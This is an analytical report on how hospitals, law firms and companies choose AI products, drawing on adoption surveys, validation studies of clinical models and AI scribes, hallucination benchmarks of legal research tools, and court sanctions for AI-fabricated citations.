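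Two characteristics predicted adoption best in 2025. Hospitals that bought their records software from Epic, the market leader, were 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than hospitals with another supplier, and hospitals in a multi-hospital system were 16 points more likely to use it than independent ones. Both comparisons are between hospitals similar in size, ownership, location, finances and other characteristics. The most profitable fifth of hospitals were 11 points more likely to use generative AI than the rest.

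In the 2024 data, the difference in generative AI adoption between hospitals that belong to a system and independent hospitals almost disappeared when Everson and colleagues also adjusted for experience with predictive AI. Systems may have adopted generative AI first because they already had the staff and technical connections from earlier AI projects.

### Do hospitals that test their AI adopt more of it?

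Everson and colleagues also examined *local evaluation*, which means testing a model on data from the hospital or its health system. The survey asked about three kinds: tests of accuracy, tests of bias, and monitoring once the model is in use. Everson and colleagues counted a kind only if the hospital applied it to most or all of its predictive models, then compared these counts with the hospitals' plans for generative AI.

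| Kinds of local evaluation | Share of hospitals with predictive AI | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | No near-term plans, or didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 28.2% | 19.4% | 52.3% |
| One | 9.7% | 61.1% | 17.6% | 21.3% |
| Two | 11.0% | 55.0% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Three | 46.7% | 40.2% | 40.2% | 19.6% |

Hospitals that did none of the three evaluations were the least likely to use generative AI, and more than half of them had no near-term plans for it. The last three rows alone could give the opposite impression, that hospitals adopt more when they test less. Everson and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that hospitals with less robust evaluation were more likely to be early adopters.

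Hospitals that did all three kinds of evaluation seem willing to adopt generative AI, but slower to do so. Two-thirds of those that weren't yet using it planned to start within a year. The share of hospitals that were either using it or planning to start within a year was 79% among those with one kind of evaluation, 76% with two, 80% with three and 48% with none.

The pattern is the same after adjustment. Hospitals with one kind of evaluation were 23.3 percentage points more likely than those with none to be using generative AI or planning to use it within a year. Among hospitals using it or planning to, those with all three kinds of evaluation were 12.1 percentage points less likely to have already started than those with only one (95% confidence interval, 4.5 to 19.6).

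Everson and colleagues suggest that the hospitals that tested most thoroughly were cautious and wanted more evidence before buying. This is plausible, but a few large hospital chains could produce much the same pattern. Only 6.5% of for-profit hospitals used generative AI in 2024, while 51.4% planned to within a year. For-profit hospitals also reported the most testing, with more than 80% of those that used predictive AI evaluating most or all of their models for accuracy and for bias. If one head office tests every model and schedules the same launch for a hundred hospitals, all hundred will appear cautious in the survey because of that office's decisions. The adjusted analysis accounts for ownership, but it can't fully separate a chain's testing practices from its launch schedule.

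Hospitals that don't evaluate AI may have fewer people available to evaluate or adopt it. Among hospitals using predictive AI in the 2024 survey, 41% of independent hospitals tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of those in health systems. More money and staff would make a hospital more likely both to test AI and to adopt it, even if the tests had no influence on what it bought.

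The survey also recorded whether hospitals tested their models, but not what they found. A hospital that tested a model, found it poor and kept it anyway would count as a thorough evaluator. The survey measured testing of predictive AI but adoption of generative AI. A sepsis score can be checked against whether the patient develops sepsis, but a generated clinical note can be inaccurate, incomplete or misleading in many ways, so a hospital that is good at checking sepsis scores may have little idea how to check notes.

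### How many hospitals test their models?

Published figures for local evaluation seem to conflict. The University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* summarises a study led by Paige Nong, which used the 2023 survey and found that 61% of hospitals evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias. In the 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI reported evaluating it for accuracy and 74% for bias.

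Most of the difference comes from what counts as evaluating. For accuracy, the 82% is made up of 71% that tested most or all of their models and 11% that tested only some or a few. For bias, the 74% splits into 57% and 17%. Nong's figures match the stricter measure, which includes only hospitals that tested most or all of their models. On a slightly different count, that measure stood at 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias in 2023. It therefore rose by 8 points for accuracy and 13 for bias in a year, while the looser measure rose only from 80% to 82% and from 73% to 74%. Hospitals that already did some testing seem to have extended it to more of their models, and few seem to have begun testing for the first time.

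Everson and colleagues get lower figures from the same 2024 survey, 66% for accuracy and 53% for bias, probably in part because they include hospitals whose models run outside the records software.

Even the strict measure doesn't measure how good the tests were. A hospital could answer "all models" after a careful study of thousands of patients or a quick look at a few dozen. In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had tested them for bias, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's technology.

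### Why do Epic's customers adopt more AI?

Epic's customers may adopt more AI because they trust the Epic brand, because Epic's software makes AI easier to connect, or because they have more money and staff. The surveys can't cleanly separate these explanations, but several details fit easier connection better than trust in the brand.

Hospitals rely on their records supplier much more for some tasks than for others. Among hospitals that used AI to draft messages for the patient portal, 77% got it only from their records supplier, and 67% did so for discharge summaries. Both tasks take place inside the patient's record. But 83% of hospitals with a patient-facing chatbot got it only from other sources, as did 73% of those that used AI to help read medical images. If hospitals simply preferred a familiar supplier, they would want its chatbot too, though the supplier may not have had a good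 one to sell.

Among hospitals with generative AI, Epic's customers were 42 percentage points more likely than similar hospitals to use tools from their records supplier, and no less likely to use tools from third parties. Some outside products also work through Epic. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) describes how Stanford Health Care worked with Epic and the speech-recognition company Nuance to connect DAX Copilot, Microsoft's note-taking product, to Epic. Clinicians start a recording in Epic's phone app, and within minutes the draft appears in the right sections of the patient's note. Without that connection, someone would have to copy the text into the note by hand after every visit.

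In 2024, Epic's customers were 22 percentage points more likely than those of Oracle, a rival supplier, to be using generative AI or planning to within a year. Among the hospitals using it or planning to, however, being an Epic customer made no clear difference to whether a hospital had already started. Hospitals that ran predictive models from their records supplier were 22 points more likely to have started than those that used only other models. An existing connection would explain this, as would trust that staff had gained from using the supplier's earlier models. Trust based on that experience may be better founded than trust in the supplier's brand.

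Purchasing power surely matters, since profitable hospitals and large systems adopt more AI. But it doesn't obviously explain the 20-point difference associated with Epic, which remains after Richwine and colleagues adjust for size, system membership and operating margin. Their measures of wealth are crude, however. Hospitals that chose Epic years ago may also have had more ambitious managers or a larger technical staff, which the survey questions wouldn't measure.

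Whether an AI tool can connect to a hospital's records depends partly on the records supplier, as well as on the technology. Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues argue in *A problem of Epic proportion* (2026) that high switching costs and poor access to Epic's systems keep smaller companies out of the market. A hospital that buys Epic's tool because a rival's tool can't reach its patient records isn't basing that choice on perceived or measured safety.

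In 2024, 80% of Epic's customers with predictive AI evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other suppliers' customers. Trust in the supplier therefore doesn't seem to lead Epic's customers to skip testing.

### Is the supplier's name a good guide to performance?

If Epic's tools reliably performed as Epic reported, a hospital could reasonably rely on the company's reputation and skip some of its own testing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's figures for its predictive tools with those from 22 outside studies. It again uses the AUC, which here measures how well a tool's scores separate patients who have the outcome from those who don't. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

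| What the tool predicts | Epic's figure | Average in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Outside researchers almost exactly reproduced Epic's figure for deterioration but found that its figure for sepsis was far too high. A buyer could not have known from the supplier's name alone which figure was accurate. Some of the other gaps between the supplier's figures and outside results may reflect which patients the researchers studied. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life index covered only people with cancer. The third covered more than 200,000 older adults and found an AUC of 0.82.

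Average scores also obscure large differences between hospitals. The first sepsis model scored between 0.54 and 0.72 across 11 sites, so it was close to useless at one hospital and moderately helpful at another. This variation is the main argument for local evaluation, because a hospital can't learn from even a good outside study which of those sites it resembles.

Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own tests had found 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures were about right. The new model beat the old one at every site.

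The new model still needs local adjustment. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. About one in eight patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with one in four at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with false alarms. All four health systems had tuned the model on their own past patients before using it, so a hospital that skips this step may get worse results.

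By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second model, although nobody had yet published a test of it at several outside sites. When independent evidence came later, it was favourable. More than 100 organisations were still using the first model, years after outside researchers had reported that it performed poorly. This is the clearest sign in the hospital data that adoption can be slow to follow measured performance. It doesn't show that those hospitals thought well of the old model. Some may never have read the studies, and others may have lacked the staff to install and tune a replacement.

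### What did hospitals know about AI note-taking when they bought it?

When the 2025 survey closed in October, 73% of hospitals were using AI to draft notes. In November, Lukac and colleagues (2025) published a randomised trial of the technology, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, and wrote that no earlier randomised trial had examined its effects. Most hospitals that use it therefore started before such a trial was published, though many had probably run their own pilots.

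Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to DAX Copilot, to a rival product, Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, Nabla cut the time spent writing each note by 9.5% compared with the usual-care group, while DAX made no clear difference. Physicians with either product reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload. The products may have made the work less tiring without shortening it. But the physicians knew which group they were in, so enthusiasm for the new tool could also have affected their answers.

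The physicians used DAX in only a third of their visits, and Nabla in slightly fewer. The survey counts a hospital as an adopter regardless of how much its clinicians use the software, so the 73% is a poor measure of how many notes AI drafts.

Other studies also find a benefit but differ on its size. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a trial in which 66 clinicians in Wisconsin received the software in three randomly assigned waves, and their burnout scores fell. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) surveyed clinicians at several centres before and after 30 days of use. The share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, but the study had no comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened without the software.

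Measured time savings are smaller than that fall might suggest. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* covers a study of five American hospitals over more than two years. Clinicians who used the software spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation but only 13 fewer in the records system overall, so a little of the time saved on notes may have gone to other work there. They saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

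Reviews have found only uncertain evidence that AI reduces workload or documentation time. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate fall in workload, of 0.71 standard deviations, but the results varied widely and the methods were generally weak. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) estimates the effect on documentation time at 0.24 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that runs from a large saving to a sizeable loss. Most of the studies it found covered just two products.

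Researchers know even less about errors than about benefits. Physicians in the trial by Lukac and colleagues reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and there was one mild safety incident. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the most common problems were missing information and wrong pronouns. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six products and found omissions in all of them, though it rated every product's notes "good" or "excellent".

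Omissions are a particular problem because a reader can't see them in the note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes a cardiology clinic where the software once turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, which any doctor would notice. It also wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient talked about past cancer treatment. That looks like an ordinary line in a medical note, so a tired doctor could sign it. A symptom the software left out would be even harder to catch, because the doctor would have to remember that the patient had mentioned it.

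This makes it risky to rely on clinicians' own reports of errors, as much of the research does. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot in which 31 physicians used the software for 7,545 notes and formally rated 356 (4.7%) of them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), clinicians checked a random selection of their own notes. They considered the product safe as long as someone reviewed every note before it went into the record. Requiring review is sensible, but clinicians have accepted wrong AI advice in experiments, so review may not catch every error.

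Published error rates for AI-drafted notes are hard to compare. *Beyond human ears* (2025) reports that studies put hallucinations at around 1% to 3%, but some count only false statements while others include omissions and inconsistencies. Doctors' own notes contain mistakes too, so a hospital needs error rates for both to know whether AI drafts are worse than the notes they replace.

Hospitals thus bought a product whose benefits their staff could feel within weeks and whose errors were hard to see. Richwine and colleagues think it spread so widely partly because hospitals perceived note-taking as low-risk. If so, perceived alignment helped drive adoption, but nobody asked the hospitals whether this was their reason. They may instead have known that the software made mistakes and decided that reducing doctors' exhaustion mattered more.

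### The error rates that Pieces advertised

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced an agreement with the company after an investigation found that the advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the software's accuracy and safety. The announcement did not include an alternative error rate.

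Pieces paid no penalty and admitted nothing. The law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* lists what the agreement required of the company for the next five years. Pieces had to explain clearly what its accuracy figures meant or have an independent auditor substantiate them. It also had to tell customers about known risks and likely misuses, and disclose any financial arrangements with people who endorsed its products.

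Pieces rejected the attorney general's account. In its reply, published in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It said the agreement didn't mention the safety of its products and concerned only how it reported hallucinations. It also said that it had classified hallucinations by severity under its own system and that no industry-wide classification existed.

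The company's last point is correct and important, but it also means buyers could not have known what the figure meant. "Severe" could cover many errors or very few. The figure also depends on the unit used. If a summary contains 20 statements and errors are rare, the rate per statement will be about a twentieth of the rate per summary.

A hospital could hardly have checked the claim on its own. If the figure meant severe errors per summary, a hospital would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. If it checked 1,000 and the true rate was ten times what Pieces advertised, it would still find no severe errors about 90% of the time. Pieces had generated more than 5 million summaries, so it was in a far better position to run such a test than any one customer.

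The case doesn't show that the advertised error rate persuaded any hospital to buy. Hospitals had other reasons for confidence, including their peers' example. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* notes that two health systems had joined a $25 million investment in the company about a week before the settlement. Pieces evidently expected buyers to care about error rates, since it advertised one. Hospitals that chose the product for its published figure would have been trying to follow measured alignment, but they would have had to take the company's word for the measurement.

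## How do law firms choose AI products?

Customers could hardly check the error rate that Pieces advertised. AI tools that answer legal questions are easier to check, because statutes and court decisions are mostly public. Several research groups have checked such tools, and one British law firm has described in some detail how it chose a product. The evidence again concerns accuracy and sources, not a model's goals or values.

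### A test of the suppliers' claims

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Both launched AI research tools in late 2023 and early 2024, and told lawyers that the tools largely avoided hallucinations. The tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the software searches the company's database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said the method cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

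In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools on 202 questions between March and May 2024. They registered the questions beforehand, so they couldn't later drop ones the tools answered well. Eighty were general questions of law, some of them from bar exam preparation. Another 70 were about differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels.

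The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. For example, if the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, "No" is a hallucination because it is false. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona* is also a hallucination, because that case is about police questioning. "Yes" with no citation is only incomplete, and so is a refusal to answer.

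| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | 17% | 47% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database, but none had a rate near zero. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it so often failed to give a complete answer. The last column, calculated from the others, shows this difference between the two products.

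LexisNexis could still defend its slogan, which covered only the links. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther Wilgarten, who never existed, it linked to a real case decided by a different judge. Few lawyers would call that answer hallucination-free. The advertisement did not give buyers the definition they needed, as with the "severe" hallucinations that Pieces counted.

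The 17% to 33% range does not show how often a lawyer would have met errors in everyday work, because Magesh and colleagues wrote many of their questions to probe known weaknesses. The tools also hallucinated often on the general questions, though. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include an error. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Thomson Reuters objected that its internal tests had found a lower rate. The article also quotes a critic who complained that the suppliers kept such data private.

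### How accurate are the tools now?

Both companies have since released newer products, and the underlying models have improved a great deal. For its *VLAIR* test in July 2025, Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 legal research questions to three specialised legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers, and lawyers and librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. The specialised products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the four products scored 74% to 78%, and a group of lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

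Graders could give partial credit, so an 80% score doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong. The result can't be compared directly with the one from 2024. A product made for lawyers was no more accurate than a general chatbot, although the specialised products scored six points higher on the quality of their sources.

Neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis appears in those results. Vals AI lets suppliers withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major supplier took part and then kept its results private. A supplier might have a fair reason to withdraw, such as having since replaced the product. But if suppliers with poor scores withdraw more often, the published scores will make the market look better than it is.

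*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the two market leaders, Westlaw and LexisNexis, on a narrower task. Both companies sell tools that survey the law of all 50 states, and LexisNexis says its tool does in minutes what used to take weeks. The study asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and compared the answers with tables compiled by government attorneys. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%. The error counts imply that the correct answer was "no" for more than half the questions, so a tool that always answered "no" would have done about as well as Westlaw's.

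When Westlaw's tool reported that a state had a given law, it was right only half the time. The LexisNexis tool was more reliable when it reported a law, but it found only 29% of the laws in the government's tables. A lawyer could notice a falsely reported law by reading the statute that the tool cited, but when a tool misses a law, there is no citation to check.

These results probably understate both products' performance. The government's tables had gaps, and the researchers corrected them only when scoring STARA, a tool some of them had helped build. The corrections raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background information they gave it.

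The error rate per answer can be much higher than the rate per claim, a difference that also made the Pieces figure hard to interpret. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) tested eight non-commercial systems built by researchers. With the best one, which used GPT-5, 1.5% of claims about European data protection law lacked support or contradicted the reference material. But its answers averaged 18 claims each, and 20% of the answers contained at least one such claim. On a national civil code in French, 8% of answers did.

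The tests suggest that by 2025 the better tools matched or beat lawyers on ordinary American legal research questions, but that AI surveys of the law across many states were still unreliable. None of the tests covers the general research products that the two market leaders sell at the end of 2026, so a firm choosing between those products has little independent data on how well they work.

The remaining errors also seem harder to spot. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender says Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI produces text that "sounds reasonable" but cites cases that do not support it. Thomson Reuters markets its newer product, CoCounsel, to small firms with the phrase "cite with confidence". In April 2026, a US appeals court dealt with a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared using CoCounsel. According to LLRX, the brief cited real cases, but some of its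 quotations were false.

### How Charles Russell Speechlys chose Harvey

In March 2025 the London law firm Charles Russell Speechlys learned that another law firm had bought the supplier of its custom AI tool, and it needed a replacement quickly. Legal Futures' *City firm outlines how it chose AI after head-to-head challenge* reports that 46 of its lawyers tried five products over two weeks on real but non-confidential work. The tasks were answering legal queries, summarising documents, drafting, translation and contract review, and each lawyer repeated the same task on every product. The firm collected about 7,000 pieces of feedback. Harvey, a general-purpose AI platform for lawyers, came first in every category.

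The firm then analysed why its lawyers preferred some products to others. Speed and accuracy did little to distinguish the products because, as the firm explains, "Lawyers assume AI will be fast and reasonably accurate". The lawyers preferred products that seemed to understand legal concepts, used the right terminology and handled complexity. According to Charles Russell Speechlys' *A practical guide to choosing the right AI tools*, ratings for drafting were the best predictor of a lawyer's overall preference, although drafting had made up only 7% of the firm's earlier AI use.

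The lawyers' ratings have two possible explanations. The products may have been about equally accurate, in which case the lawyers sensibly chose on other grounds. This is quite possible, because the four products in Vals AI's research test were within three points of one another. Or the products may have differed in accuracy and the lawyers couldn't tell. The ratings would look much the same in both cases, so they support the idea that impressions outweigh measured accuracy less strongly than they seem to.

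Partners, however, told the firm that they wanted accuracy and depth of reasoning, and senior associates wanted reliable citations. Lawyers who handle disputes gave all the products lower scores, and the firm identified citation reliability as a weakness. It advised suppliers that good citations and visible reasoning build trust far more than speed does. So "accuracy is assumed" may describe the average lawyer in the trial better than it describes those who handle disputes.

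### What such ratings can and cannot detect

A lawyer who tries a product on a familiar task can tell whether it has misunderstood the question, drafted an unusable clause or missed a point the lawyer already knew about. These are real failures, and a public benchmark might not include similar work. Repeating each task on all five products also made the comparison fairer than separate pilots would have been.

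The ratings are much weaker evidence about citations. Someone has to read a case to find out whether it supports a sentence, and the firm's suppliers ran 90-minute sessions with feedback after each one, which leaves little time for that. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an evaluation should examine each important claim together with the authority offered for it, considering jurisdiction and date. A one-to-five rating for "accuracy" may record only that nothing looked wrong, and a language model can use the right legal terms in a sentence that the cited source contradicts.

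The 7,000 ratings are also weaker evidence than they sound. Each lawyer gave about 150 ratings, or 30 per product, and one lawyer's 30 ratings of a product are not independent. A lawyer who enjoyed using Harvey may have rated it higher on everything. That would help Harvey come first in every category, and it would also make drafting scores "predict" overall preference, since the same lawyers gave both. It is also possible that Harvey was the best product at every task.

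The lawyers also knew whose product they were rating, because each supplier had demonstrated its own. Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers' Drafting Time in Half, UK's Ashurst Says* reports that in an earlier trial at the law firm Ashurst, a panel of four lawyers judged case summaries without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Charles Russell Speechlys could not easily have hidden a product's interface from the people using it, but it could have had colleagues grade the outputs blind.

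The choice of participants probably distorted the results less. Charles Russell Speechlys called them "superusers" of its old tool when it announced the result in July 2025, and its later analysis found that heavy users scored products up to 0.7 points higher than occasional users. If the participants were equally generous to all five products, they inflated the scores without changing the ranking.

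Checking some of the products' output against known answers would have taken little effort. If each of the 46 lawyers had looked up the citations in three answers from each product, they would have checked 138 answers per product. If one product had a bad citation in 5% of its answers and another in 15%, the lawyers would have expected to find about 7 such answers from the first and 21 from the second. That difference is usually enough to tell two products apart, but 138 answers each would not have been enough to separate 5% from 7%.

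Harvey did have measured results in its favour. In an earlier Vals AI study, from February 2025, it scored highest in five of the six tasks it entered, with 94.8% for answering questions about documents, according to an article reposted by Xira. Suppliers chose which tasks to enter, and legal research was not among those reported. Still, the product that impressed the lawyers had also done well under independent grading on some of the same kinds of work, so the case can't show that impressions led the firm to a worse product.

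### Clients who ask for a product by name

Asplund's *Director of Innovation at large law firm on why firms adopt Harvey* is a 2026 interview with an anonymous director, published by Sacra, a company that sells research to investors. The director says that clients push the firm towards Harvey because they have seen it in the news and in sponsorship deals. Some clients insist that the firm use the same tools they do, while others refuse to let it use AI on their work.

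The director describes Legora, Harvey's Swedish rival, as stronger at running several agents in parallel, at international law and at drafting from a large set of uploaded documents. But Legora is less well known in the United States and connects less well to other legal software. The firm holds licences for Harvey and has negotiated terms with Legora, so brand affects how many licences it buys for each product more than it rules either out.

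The director says that a product clients request moves to the front of the queue but goes through the same security and procurement reviews as any other. This contradicts the AI-generated summary above the interview, which says client pressure "overrides" the firm's own evaluations. The process usually takes about six months, and security takes the most time. The firm rejects any tool that trains on its data or lets data leave its control, but a product that passes the security review can still give wrong answers.

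The firm judges quality mainly by running a small pilot and surveying the users. Lawyers sometimes run a finished matter through a new tool and compare the result with what they already know, which is an informal local evaluation. The director also looks for "chemistry" with the salesperson or founder, partly because that person will help persuade colleagues to use the tool. Users' enthusiasm doesn't always predict use. About half a dozen junior lawyers said they couldn't live without one product, then didn't use it once the firm had bought it.

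One anonymous director's account can't show how common such pressure is. In a survey published by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI to law firms, 59% of corporate clients and 44% of government clients wanted their lawyers to use generative AI. This supports the director's claim that clients want firms to use AI, but not that they want Harvey in particular.

### Access without much trust

A survey of more than 200 leaders in law firms and company legal departments suggests that trust in AI has lagged far behind adoption, so trust may not be why lawyers buy it. In Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Access at 83%, But Trust Issues Remain*, 83% of respondents reported broad access to AI in 2026, up from 61% in 2025, but only 22.1% had high trust in its output. They said 69.7% of outputs needed targeted edits or extensive rework. Factor, the company behind the survey, sells legal services in which people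 check the AI's work, so it benefits from the message that AI needs checking.

The gap makes sense if lawyers expect to review the tool's output. A draft that needs an hour of correction may still save two hours of writing. Teams with high trust were three times as likely to report a positive return on their investment. Trust may lead people to use the tools more, or teams with better tools may come to trust them.

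Lawyers trust some kinds of AI product more than others. Particle News, summarising a British survey by LexisNexis, which sells legal AI tools, reports that 88% of respondents had greater trust in legal tools that draw on verified sources, and 75% worried about inaccurate or invented output. The Vals AI results support this preference on sources but not on accuracy, where ChatGPT did as well as the legal tools.

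Clients and other lay people are in a worse position to judge. In three experiments with a total of 288 people, Schneiders and colleagues (2025) compared legal advice from a language model with advice from lawyers. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. In a separate experiment, participants could tell the two apart more often than chance, so an inability to recognise AI writing may not explain the preference. People can be willing to act on wrong advice, and these participants were not choosing a product or a law firm. But the result is a reason to be careful about treating client requests as evidence of quality, particularly when the clients don't have their own lawyers.

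### Have court sanctions made firms check more?

Courts can punish a lawyer who files invented citations, which gives firms a strong reason to check them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about hallucinated material in court cases. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions in December 2025, and Vaquill, a legal AI company, found 2,184 in October 2026. Many involve people who represent themselves. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to early October.

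Sanctions have not stopped lawyers from filing false citations, but we can't tell from the number of cases whether lawyers check more than they used to. Far more lawyers now use AI, and judges and opponents have learned to look for false citations. If use had tripled while the share of careless filings halved, the count would still have risen by half. Courts also rule long after the mistake. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 in sanctions in November 2026 over a brief from the year before.

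Firms appear to have changed their written rules. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered a lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a lesson to others. Courts have also become more specific about who must do the checking. The appeals court in the CoCounsel case faulted the lawyer for leaving it to staff, and the ABA Journal reports that a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up his opponent's citations.

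Lawyers do not always follow their firm's written rules on AI. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms on Wall Street, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a motion containing AI hallucinations. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the opposing firm found the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell already had what it called comprehensive policies and training on AI. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that its lawyers had not followed them and that a second review also missed the errors.

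We can't judge from one firm's lapse how often such reviews succeed, because judges never see the false citations that reviewers catch. To learn whether checking has improved, researchers could draw a random sample of court filings from each year, look up every citation, and compare the error rates.

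## What do companies weigh when they choose an AI supplier?

The lawyers at Charles Russell Speechlys mostly took accuracy for granted, but managers in other industries call it very important more often than any other factor. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 3,003 American managers who make or influence their companies' decisions. At companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78% called "accuracy and quality of outputs" very important in deciding whether to keep or change an AI platform. Security, privacy and data handling came second at 75%, and 73% called legal and compliance requirements very important. Total cost ranked eighth of twelve factors, at 52%.

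This counts against the idea that impressions outweigh validated safety, at least where safety means accuracy and data protection. But the managers rated each factor separately, so they could call every factor very important without saying how much accuracy they would give up for a lower price or a familiar name. "Accuracy and quality" also combines two things, since an answer can be well written but wrong. The margin of error is four points, so the top three factors are practically tied.

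### Do buyers act on what they say?

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, what people say they want, from *revealed preferences*, what their choices imply. Morning Consult's figures on recent changes are a little closer to revealed preferences. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI setup in the past year, 49% of managers named better quality or performance as a major reason, 48% named security or data governance, and 22% named lower cost. These are still the managers' own explanations, and few people would tell a pollster that a polished demonstration persuaded them to buy a product.

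Cost probably matters more than the ranking suggests. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), published the month before the survey, reports that companies had "sticker shock" over their AI bills. A company may well choose a supplier for quality and worry about the price only when the bill arrives. Earlier surveys also differ on price. Willison (2024) quotes one by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, in which companies cited price (44%) almost as often as security and safety (46%), and about as often as performance (42%), as a reason for moving to a new language model. By mid-2025, Menlo Ventures was reporting that companies switched for performance, not price.

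Few companies switch suppliers. In the 2025 survey, 66% of respondents had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 23% had kept the same model, and 11% had changed supplier. So if an impression decides the first purchase, its effect could last for years. But customers may also stay because the product works, and many large companies use products from several suppliers and can compare them.

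### How do buyers judge accuracy?

Morning Consult does not report how companies decide which platform is more accurate. The best evidence comes from people who build products on other companies' models. They have to choose a model, but they usually know more about AI than a purchasing department.

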